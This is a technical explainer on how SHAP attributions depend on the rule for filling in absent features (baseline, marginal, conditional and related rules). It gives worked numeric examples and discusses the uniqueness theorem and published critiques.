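# Missingness semantics in SHAP: how absent features are modelled and why the rule must match the data

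## What SHAP computes and why absent features need a rule

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides a prediction, such as an applicant's credit score, among the model's inputs, or features, which might include income, age and number of late payments. Each feature receives a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, the de facto standard for this kind of explanation.

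One way to attribute a linear model's prediction to its features is to multiply each feature's value by its coefficient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this product measures the feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, which is unrealistic for a feature such as height. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no single coefficient per feature, so SHAP uses a procedure from game theory instead. That procedure also requires a choice of comparison, and the choice is harder to make.

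### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the procedure in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. Given the profit for every possible group of employees, the company can calculate how much each person adds to each group and pay them a weighted average of those amounts.

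In SHAP, features take the place of employees. A coalition S is a set of features that the calculation treats as known. The other features are absent: their real values exist, but the calculation withholds them. The value function v(S) assigns a model output to every coalition. With d features in all, the attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

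Here N is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S, and the fraction is the weight of that change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret the weight as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when features are revealed one at a time in random order. The attribution for feature i is then the average change in output when i is revealed, over all possible orders.

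Aaron Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives a made-up example in which an analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The estimate is 0.10 with no facts and 0.98 with all three. How much the fever changes the estimate depends on what the analyst already knows.

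| Facts already known | Estimate before fever | Estimate after fever | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 1/3 |
| No cough | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 | 1/6 |
| Positive swab | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.03 | 1/6 |
| No cough and positive swab | 0.93 | 0.98 | +0.05 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum gives the fever an attribution of about 0.072. The same calculation gives about 0.842 for the swab and about −0.033 for the missing cough. Before rounding, the three attributions add up to 0.88, the difference between 0.10 and 0.98.

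That is no accident. Whatever the order, the changes lead step by step from v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, to the full prediction f(x), so their average covers the same distance:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

Lundberg and Lee call v(∅) the base value, and they call this property local accuracy. Game theorists know it as efficiency.

### How the charts show it

The SHAP software usually draws a single prediction as a waterfall chart with one row per feature. The chart starts at the base value at the bottom, and each row adds its contribution until the total reaches the prediction at the top. Red bars raise the total and blue bars lower it. Rows are ordered by the size of their contribution, and by default the chart shows at most ten, with the smallest contributions merged into one row. The SHAP reference manual describes the base value as the "prior expectation under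 the background data distribution", which is the average output over a sample of inputs.

The documentation page for SHAP's *waterfall plot* uses a model that predicts from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 gets a large negative bar, which means it lowers the predicted log-odds of a high income. A second chart on the page shows that, across the data, a low capital gain lowers the prediction more than no capital gain does. A waterfall plot cannot show that pattern by itself. It shows where the bars start, but not what the software substituted for the features it withheld, and the length of every bar depends on that substitution.

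### One definition, three absence rules

Fisher's analyst could give a probability knowing only about the fever, but most trained models need a complete row of inputs to return an output. v({fever}) is therefore undefined until someone chooses an absence rule, which determines what to fill in for the other features. More generally, Chen and colleagues note that a machine-learning model is not a coalitional game by default, so the user has to define one from it.

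Lundberg and Lee define theirs in four lines of algebra, equations 9 to 12 of the paper. In the formulas below, x is the input to explain, z is a random input from the data, and the subscripts S and S̄ mark the known and the absent features. The first two lines write the same definition in two notations:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known values. Lundberg and Lee use it as a substitute for the model's output on an input with missing values, because most models cannot process such an input. The formula follows the conditional rule, which draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones.

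The next line assumes that the features are independent of one another:

$$v(S) \approx E\bigl[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Now the absent features come from the data at large, without regard to the known values. This is the marginal rule. The last line assumes in addition that the model is linear:

$$v(S) \approx f\bigl(x_S, E[z_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

This rule sets each absent feature to its mean and no longer averages over model outputs. It is therefore a fixed-baseline rule, with the average input as the baseline.

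Suppose a model uses weight and body mass index, and weight is known but body mass index is absent. The conditional rule fills in only body mass index values that occur in people of that weight. The marginal rule fills in values from everyone, including some that a person of that weight could hardly have. Using the mean as reference always fills in the average body mass index.

Lundberg and Lee present these lines as successive approximations to one quantity, which is accurate as long as the assumptions hold. If the absent features are independent of the known ones, the conditional and marginal averages are equal. If the model is linear, the average output equals the output at the average input. But columns in real tables are usually correlated, and people mostly use SHAP for nonlinear models. Each line then defines a different value function and so gives different attributions for the same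 prediction.

Later authors have taken different lines of the derivation as the definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites Lundberg and Lee for the conditional rule, which it calls standard. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) cites the same paper for the marginal rule. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) writes down the conditional expectation, calls it standard, and then assumes independent features, "as is standard". Lundberg and Lee's earlier version, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), named the attributions "expectation Shapley" values after the conditional expectation. So saying that someone computed SHAP values does not specify the absence rule. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore treat Shapley values as a family of definitions and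 compare eight of them.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

People often justify SHAP by a theorem in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. The theorem concerns explanations that start from a constant and add one number for each feature that is present. It states that Shapley values are the only such attributions with three desirable properties: local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, the feature's attribution must not fall. Missingness comes up again below.

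The paper states the theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", which turns a list of present and absent features back into an input the model can process. This mapping is the absence rule. Once it is fixed, there is only one way to divide the result among the features, but the theorem doesn't help choose the rule. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list a fixed value function among the theorem's assumptions, and describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution.

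Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) go further in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, arguing that the Shapley value can be applied in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness result becomes "meaningless". This is too strong as a criticism of the theorem, and they agree that the earlier proofs are not wrong. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem to justify one particular chart.

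SHAP involves two functions, the model f and the value function v, and the theorem's guarantees apply to v. A feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero, but a feature that the model does not use may still change v if the absence rule lets its value affect the values filled in for other features. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the choice of value function.

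Fisher also shows that Lundberg and Lee's theorem needs symmetry, the requirement that two features with identical contributions get identical attributions, although they state that they can do without it. Crediting each feature with the change it makes in a single fixed order, say cough, then fever, then swab, satisfies both local accuracy and consistency, and so does any weighted mixture of orders. Adding symmetry restores the equal weights of the Shapley formula and repairs the theorem, but it still does not specify the rule for absent features.

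The missingness property does not determine what the model receives in place of an absent feature when SHAP evaluates a coalition. It requires only that a feature marked as missing in the input being explained get an attribution of zero. Usually every feature of that input is present, so the property has no effect, and Fisher leaves it out of the theorem for that reason.

The two are easy to confuse. Sarpong and Commey restate missingness as zero attribution for any feature whose value equals the reference value. This differs from the condition in the 2017 paper, though it holds under a fixed-baseline rule because replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing.

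### One prediction, three charts

A small example shows how much the rule can matter. A model has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 100 if A = 1 and 0 otherwise, so it does not use B. But in the data, A and B usually agree. Out of every 100 rows, 45 have A = B = 1, 45 have A = B = 0, and the two mixed combinations have 5 each. The input to explain is (1,1), for which the model outputs 100.

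With two features there are only two orders, so every weight is one half:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{B\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\})\bigr]$$

When A is known to be 1, the output is 100 under every rule, so the rules can differ only in v(∅) and v({B}), where A is absent.

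- **Fixed baseline (0,0).** An absent A becomes 0, so v(∅) and v({B}) are both 0.
- **Marginal rule.** An absent A comes from all 100 rows. Half of them have A = 1, so both values are 50.
- **Conditional rule.** With nothing known, the average is again 50. Once B = 1 is known, only the 50 rows with B = 1 count. Of these, 45 have A = 1, so v({B}) is 90.

| Absence rule | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A,B}) | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
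|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Marginal | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 50 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 20 |

In the last row, A gets ½(100 − 50) + ½(100 − 90) = 30 and B gets ½(90 − 50) + ½(100 − 100) = 20. The attributions in every row add up to 100 minus the base value, as SHAP requires.

The fixed-baseline chart starts at 0 and has one bar of 100, so a reader concludes that the whole score is due to A. The marginal chart starts at 50 and has one bar of 50. Its reader also credits A alone, but with half as much, because this chart compares the row with an average row instead of a row of zeros.

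The conditional chart also starts at 50, but it attributes 20 points of the 50-point rise to B. B receives this credit because it carries information about A. Learning only that B = 1 raises the expected output from 50 to 90, and the formula credits B with half of that 40-point increase. The model does not use B, and changing B would not lower the score, though a reader of the chart will probably conclude otherwise.

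The size of B's bar therefore depends on the data, even though the model stays the same. If A and B were independent, v({B}) would be 50 and the conditional chart would match the marginal one. If they always agreed, v({B}) would be 100, and A and B would get 25 each.

Lundberg and Lee's last approximation replaces absent features with their averages, and the average of A is 0.5. If the model is written as 100 × A, its output at that value is 50, and the chart matches the marginal one. If the model is written as "100 if A equals 1, otherwise 0", its output is 0, and A's bar grows to 100. The two versions give the same output for every row of the data but differ at A = 0.5, a value that appears in no row.

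## Filling in absent features with reference values or background samples

The fixed-baseline and marginal rules both keep the known values from the row being explained. The fixed-baseline rule copies the absent values from one chosen reference row, while the marginal rule copies them from each row of a background sample in turn. Both are easy to compute because neither needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another. According to *RelShap* (2026), the most widely deployed implementation of the marginal rule is the default setting of Kernel SHAP, the method from Lundberg and Lee's paper that works with any model.

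### One reference row or many

Let x be the input to explain and x′ the reference input. The fixed-baseline rule defines

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

One call to the model gives v(S) exactly. The base value is f(x′), so the chart explains the difference between the model's outputs for two particular rows. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley.

The marginal rule repeats this for m background rows z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵐ⁾ and averages the outputs:

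$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The Shapley formula is linear in v, so averaging over the background rows before or after applying it gives the same result. A marginal attribution is therefore the average of m fixed-baseline attributions, one for each background row. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove this in *The Explanation Game* and conclude that a marginal chart summarises many comparisons between the input and individual rows. In the two-feature example above, A gets 100 points against a row with A = 0 and 0 points against a row with A = 1. Half the rows are of each kind, so A's marginal attribution is 50.

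Averaging attributions over background samples can hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explain a five-feature model's prediction of 210 bike rentals in a given hour. The hour of the day has an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it has the largest absolute attribution of the five features in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual background samples. The hour raises the prediction compared with some hours and lowers it compared with others, and these effects nearly cancel in the average.

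The size of the background sample also affects how precise the attributions are. With 100 randomly chosen rows, Merrick and Taly got an attribution of −10 for the hour, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software issued a warning if a user supplied more than 100 background rows.

### Drawing each feature separately

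Under the marginal rule, one background row supplies all the absent values. If income and debt are both absent, their replacements come from the same person, so any relation between them is preserved. The rule breaks only the relation between absent and known features.

Two other rules preserve less of the data's structure. The product-of-marginals rule draws each absent feature separately from its own column, so the income may come from one person and the debt from another. Quantitative Input Influence, an explanation method older than SHAP, uses this rule. The uniform rule draws each absent feature from anywhere in its range, with rare and common values equally likely. Merrick and Taly trace it to another early method, IME, though they find the IME papers unclear on this.

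Sundararajan and Najmi show with an example that the marginal and product-of-marginals rules differ. Two features are both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half, and the model multiplies them. Under the marginal rule, the base value is the average output over real rows, which is 0.5. Under the product-of-marginals rule, the two values are drawn separately, so both are 1 only a quarter of the time and the base value is 0.25. For the input (1,1), the attributions must therefore add up to 0.5 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second.

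Merrick and Taly compare the rules on an invented hiring model for a moving company. The model outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% men who don't, and 10% women who don't. The table shows how each rule explains the score of a man who lifts well. Its first row, added here for comparison, uses a woman who doesn't lift well as the fixed baseline.

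| Absence rule | Base value | Attribution of being male | Attribution of lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model's output depends equally on both features, but the marginal rule gives lifting nine times as much credit as sex. This is because 90% of the applicants are men, so being male hardly distinguishes this applicant from the rest. The value of 0.05 for sex is a reasonable measure of how much being male sets him apart from the other applicants, but it would be badly misleading as evidence about discrimination, since the model rejects every woman.

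The uniform rule avoids this asymmetry, but it can compare the input with cases that rarely occur. Merrick and Taly show this with a model that estimates the probability of a high income from census data. The person they examine has no capital gain, like more than 90% of people in the data. A uniform draw over the range of capital gains is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every comparison is with someone who has a capital gain, often a large one. Switching from the marginal rule to the uniform rule raises the base value from 0.24 to 0.82 and changes the attribution of capital gain from −0.03 to −0.79.

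Nearly all of the −0.03 comes from 4.4% of the background rows. When Merrick and Taly grouped the rows by the attributions they produced, these rows formed one group, which gave capital gain an average attribution of −0.70.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the marginal rule is more common than these two because it assumes less. It assumes that the absent features are independent of the known ones, but not that they are independent of one another.

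### The linear case

For a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the calculation collapses to one line. When feature i joins a coalition, its value changes from x′ᵢ to xᵢ and every other term stays the same. The output changes by the same amount whichever features are already known, so the average over coalitions is that amount:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The marginal rule replaces x′ᵢ with the mean of feature i in the background data. The product-of-marginals rule gives the same result, because drawing columns separately does not change their means. The uniform rule uses the midpoint of the range instead. For linear models, choosing among these rules therefore means choosing a reference value for each feature.

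The formula also shows that a feature equal to its reference gets a bar of zero, however large its coefficient. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person of average height and weight. With the average as the reference, both features get zero, even though the model uses both. With a fixed baseline, a feature that matches its reference gets zero in any model, linear or not. A zero bar can therefore mean that the model does not use the feature or that the person's value matches the reference.

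If the model is nonlinear, the marginal rule can give a large attribution to a feature at its average value. Suppose a model squares its only feature and the background data consist of −1 and 1. The base value is then 1. An input of 0, the background mean, has an output of 0, so its attribution is −1.

### Zero, mean and median

In most tables, zero is an ordinary value. For example, a credit model subtracts 20 points for each late payment and 2 points for every $1,000 of debt. Ten past applicants serve as background data. Six have no late payments and the others have 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the median is 0 and the mean is 1. Their median debt is $4,000, but a few large debts pull the mean up to $10,000. A new applicant has two late payments and owes $6,000.

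| Reference | Attribution of two late payments | Attribution of $6,000 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40 | −12 |
| Median | −40 | −4 |
| Mean | −20 | +8 |

All three charts are correct, even though the same debt lowers the score in two of them and raises it in the third. Each chart compares the applicant's debt with a different reference value, and the applicant owes more than zero and more than the median, but less than the average.

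Data preparation can switch between these references without anyone noticing. Many developers standardise numerical columns by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that zero stands for the average. Code that sets absent features to zero then attributes +8 points to the debt, instead of the −12 it would give on the raw column. Chen and colleagues find the same problem with a gender column. Under an all-zeros reference, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero if the column codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

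Filling in zero for late payments gives the applicant a spotless record, not an unknown one, and the model scores it accordingly. A zero reference suits someone who wants to compare the applicant with a person who has no debts and no late payments. In a standardised column, zero is the mean, so the two references are equivalent.

In a linear model, the mean can stand for "unknown" because it gives the same attributions as averaging over all background rows. In other models, the attributions may differ. Suppose the credit model instead subtracts 60 points from anyone with three or more late payments. Two of the ten past applicants lose 60 points, so the average loss is 12. The mean is one late payment, and an applicant with one late payment loses nothing. Someone with a clean record would therefore get +12 for it under the marginal rule but 0 with the mean as reference. Means also make little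 sense for categories. Chen and colleagues point out that the mean of a gender column is a person who is half male and half female.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values, and in a 0/1 column it is normally the more common value. But a typical value is still a definite one. In the example with the 60-point penalty, the median applicant has no late payments and loses no points, so the median fails in the same way as the mean. Medians taken column by column may also form a combination of values that no real person has. The median works as a stand-in for "unknown" only where replacing a feature with it gives about the same output as averaging over the background data, which a developer can check directly.

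Chen and colleagues prefer a distribution of reference values, partly because they doubt that a neutral reference always exists. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say the fixed-baseline rule takes little computation but is highly sensitive to the reference.

Choosing a reference is no easier in physics. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations. Setting a whole field to zero removes all the mass in the sample, while setting it to its mean keeps the total mass but spreads it evenly. On one sample of flow through a porous material, the two references produced very different attribution maps. The choice did not meaningfully change the explanations' faithfulness scores, so a user could not have told from the scores that the reference mattered. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the reference together with the attributions.

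### Whom the background data contain

Using a background sample instead of a single reference requires choosing which rows to include. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes SHAP attributions as answers to the question "why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. Changing the background population changes this average, and usually the attributions as well.

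Merrick and Taly use data from Lending Club, a US lending company. Their model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, and they assume a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. They explain why one high-income applicant was rejected with a risk score of 0.28, comparing the applicant first with all applicants and then with only the accepted ones.

| Background data | Base value | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
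|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first row, credit score, income and debt ratio appear to have had nothing to do with the rejection, because the applicant resembles the average applicant on these features. But the average applicant is rejected too. Someone who wants to know why they were turned down when others were not needs the comparison in the second row, where these three features together add 0.07 to the risk.

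US credit rules let lenders compare a rejected applicant with either of two groups. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons in a credit-scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. If a scorecard simply adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly the marginal attributions with the chosen group as background data. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. It doesn't require the two to agree, and the Lending Club figures suggest that they often won't.

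The same applies outside lending. Chen and colleagues mention comparing an older man's risk of death with that of other older men, which leaves little of the difference to attribute to age and sex. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) examines forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection. If the reference is the long-run mean state, the attributions explain why a forecast differs from one that starts at the mean. If replacement values come from real states close to the current one, the attributions show how the forecast depends on small, realistic changes.

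These differences are not sampling noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a sample from another population changes the distribution that SHAP is approximating. A larger sample from the same population only gives a more precise estimate of the same attributions.

Even "compared with the average" can mean more than one thing, because there may be no row with an average output. In the two-feature example, the base value is 50 but no row scores 50. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, therefore proposes using only real rows whose predictions are close to the average. Such a sample can have the same base value as the full data but give different attributions, because the base value depends only on the average prediction, while the values of other coalitions depend on the rows themselves. When few rows score near the average,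 the method has to accept rows further away, and in the two-feature example it would find no close rows. Hentschel's more general advice to decide on the question before picking rows that fit it still holds up well.

### Sundararajan and Najmi's case for a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi defend the fixed-baseline rule with a uniqueness theorem of their own. Unlike Lundberg and Lee's theorem, it states its conditions, or axioms, in terms of the model f instead of the value function v:

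- **Dummy:** an unused feature gets an attribution of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions alone, provided the model, the input and the baseline all change together.
- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls when a feature rises, a higher value of that feature never gets a lower attribution.
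- **Symmetry:** if the model treats two features alike, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all five axioms, given that attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′) and some minor technical conditions hold. The third axiom explains the error in the standardised debt column. When debt is standardised, a reference of $0 must become the standardised value of $0, which is negative. Leaving the reference at 0 changed it from a person with no debt to a person with average debt.

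Averaging over baselines preserves the first, second and fourth axioms, so the marginal rule also satisfies them. It satisfies symmetry only if the two features are interchangeable in the background data. They aren't in the hiring example, which is why being male gets 0.05 and lifting well gets 0.45. The conditional rule can violate the dummy axiom, as when it gave 20 points to the unused feature B.

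Sundararajan and Najmi also give a practical reason for choosing a baseline that shares some of the applicant's values. Someone refused a loan can finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a bar of zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. This uses the same property that made the zero bars ambiguous earlier.

The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it leaves open the hardest choice, which is what baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind takes effort, and that sometimes no candidate is compelling. In that case they suggest averaging over random baselines, which brings back the marginal rule and the question of whom to include in the background sample.

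The axioms are open to dispute as well. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method that satisfies the axioms is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, a model that cubes the sum of two features outputs 216 for the input (5,1). With a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley splits this into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves find the Integrated Gradients split a bit more principled.

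### Inputs that never occur

All four rules evaluate the model on inputs that mix values from two sources. With 10 features there are 1,024 coalitions, and all but the empty and full ones produce such mixtures. With 100 background rows, the marginal rule therefore creates 102,200 mixed inputs. Some may match real cases by coincidence, as *RelShap* notes, but when features are strongly related, many will be off-data.

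The model's output for inputs that never occur in the data can dominate a SHAP chart. Suppose features A and B are always equal and each is 1 half the time, so the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). The model outputs 0 whenever A = 0, 100 at (1,1) and 1,100 at (1,0). The input to explain is (1,1).

Under the marginal rule, the base value is the average of 0 and 100, which is 50. When only A = 1 is known, B comes from the data at large. Half the time it is 0, so v({A}) is the average of 1,100 and 100, or 600. When only B = 1 is known, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v({B}) is 50. The attributions are

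$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(600-50) + \tfrac12(100-50) = 300$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12(50-50) + \tfrac12(100-600) = -250$$

The chart shows bars of +300 and −250 for a prediction only 50 points above the base value. The conditional rule never evaluates the model at (1,0), because when either feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too. The output is then 100, and A and B get 25 points each.

| Absence rule | v(∅) | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A,B}) | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
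|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 100 | 600 | −500 |
| Marginal | 50 | 600 | 50 | 100 | 300 | −250 |
| Product of marginals | 300 | 600 | 50 | 100 | 175 | −375 |
| Conditional | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The fixed baseline makes the problem worse because it evaluates (1,0) at full weight. The product-of-marginals rule, which here is the same as drawing 0 or 1 uniformly, also distorts the base value. It starts the chart at 300, although the model never outputs more than 100 for a real case, so the highest score in the data looks unusually low.

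Choosing the background rows more carefully would not help, because both kinds of row in this example are real and the impossible input appears only when the rule combines them. Hentschel also acknowledges that selecting rows by their predictions controls where the chart starts, but not whether the combined inputs are realistic.

Whether +300 and −250 are wrong depends on what the chart is for. They correctly report that this model reacts violently to B when A is 1. But nothing in the data determines how the model should behave there. If its output at (1,0) is c instead of 1,100, the marginal attributions are

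$$\phi_A = 25 + \frac{c}{4}, \qquad \phi_B = 25 - \frac{c}{4}$$

With c = 0 the two features share the credit equally, and with c = 100 all of it goes to A. Changing c never affects the model's predictions for real cases, so someone who controls the model can also use off-data inputs to manipulate what its charts show.

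## Filling in absent features from the ones that are known

The conditional rule sets v(S) to the model's average output over all rows that share the known values. This preserves the relation between known and absent features, which the marginal rule breaks, so the conditional rule never produces an off-data input if it uses the true data distribution. But the marginal rule needs only a sample of rows, while the conditional rule needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for every coalition. Nobody knows these distributions for real data, and each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions.

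### Two correlated features in a linear model

A linear model with two features shows exactly what the rule does. Let f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Assume also that they follow a joint normal distribution, so that the expected value of one feature is r times the value of the other. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show that for a linear model, averaging the outputs is the same as replacing each absent feature with its expected value given the known ones. The four coalitions therefore have the values

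$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v(\{1\}) = b_1x_1 + b_2\,r x_1,$$

$$v(\{2\}) = b_2x_2 + b_1\,r x_2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2.$$

Each of the two orders has weight one half, so the first feature's attribution is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[b_1x_1 + r b_2x_1\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[b_1x_1 - r b_1x_2\bigr] = b_1x_1 + \frac r2\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$$

The marginal rule gives only the first term, b₁x₁. In the bracket, b₂x₁ is credit feature 1 gains for helping to predict feature 2, and b₁x₂ is credit it loses because feature 2 helps to predict it. Feature 2 gets the same correction with the opposite sign, so the total doesn't change.

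Setting b₂ = 0 removes feature 2 from the model but not from the chart:

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 - \frac r2\,b_1x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac r2\,b_1x_2$$

With b₁ = 10 and r = 0.8, three inputs give the following attributions.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Marginal rule: features 1 and 2 | Conditional rule: features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 and 0 | 6 and 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | 10 and 0 | 14 and −4 |
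| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −8 and 8 |

In the last row, the prediction equals the base value. The marginal chart is empty, while the conditional chart has two long bars that cancel. Someone who knew only that x₂ = 2 would expect x₁ to be 1.6 and the output to be 16. Learning that x₁ is 0 then lowers the expected output by 16. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be learned gives +8 for x₂ and −8 for x₁.

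The factor of one half comes from how the Shapley formula treats overlapping information. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) splits a prediction into one term for each group of features and shows that the formula divides each term equally among the features in its group. Here the term for the pair is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which equals −r(b₂x₁ + b₁x₂). Because the model only adds its features up, this term comes entirely from their correlation. A model that multiplied two independent features would also have a term for the pair, and the formula would split it the same way. Enouen and Liu conclude that the attributions cannot distinguish redundant features from features that work together.

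### Bars for features the model does not use

Sundararajan and Najmi constructed a more extreme case. The model outputs y² and doesn't use its other feature, x. Nearly all the rows are (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers, with outputs of 1 and 4. The row to explain, (5,5), is very rare and has an output of 25. The base value is about 2.5, so the attributions must sum to 22.5. Since 5 occurs only in that row, learning either value identifies the row and raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 22.5, and averaging over both orders gives x and y 11.25 each.

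The same happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. They used Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement in the model. The conditional rule still gave the other seven features nonzero attributions, while the fixed-baseline rule gave them zero.

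The rule can also give a feature a lower attribution when its value goes up, even in a model that simply adds the feature. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain the rows (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) equally often. For the input (1,0), y gets about +16.1. For (1,1), where both y and the prediction are higher, y gets about −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected prediction through x, the far more important feature.

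Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional rule violates linearity, but their example changes which features are included in the explanation. They explain y² with y as the only feature, which gives y the full 22.5. Then they explain y² + x with both features, and y gets 13.25, although adding x to the model should not have affected y's share. If both features are included throughout, there is no violation, because y gets 11.25 from the model y² and 2 from the model x, which add up to 13.25. The drop from 22.5 to 11.25 for y² shows that including a feature the model doesn't use can halve the attribution of one it does use.

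### When no two rows match

The most direct way to estimate v(S) is to average the model's outputs over the training rows that match the known values exactly. This works for a few features with a few values each, but it fails for continuous measurements because hardly any two rows have the same values.

Suppose every value in the row to explain is unique in the data. Then any coalition with at least one known feature matches only the row itself, and its value is f(x). The first feature in each order takes the whole difference from the base value, and the features after it get nothing. Each of the d features comes first in one d-th of the orders, so each gets the same attribution:

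$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\varnothing)}{d}$$

The model does not affect how this estimate divides the credit among features. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gives all ten features identical attributions, including the seven the model does not use. They then tried treating rows as matching if the rows differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the two thresholds gave different attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose between them.

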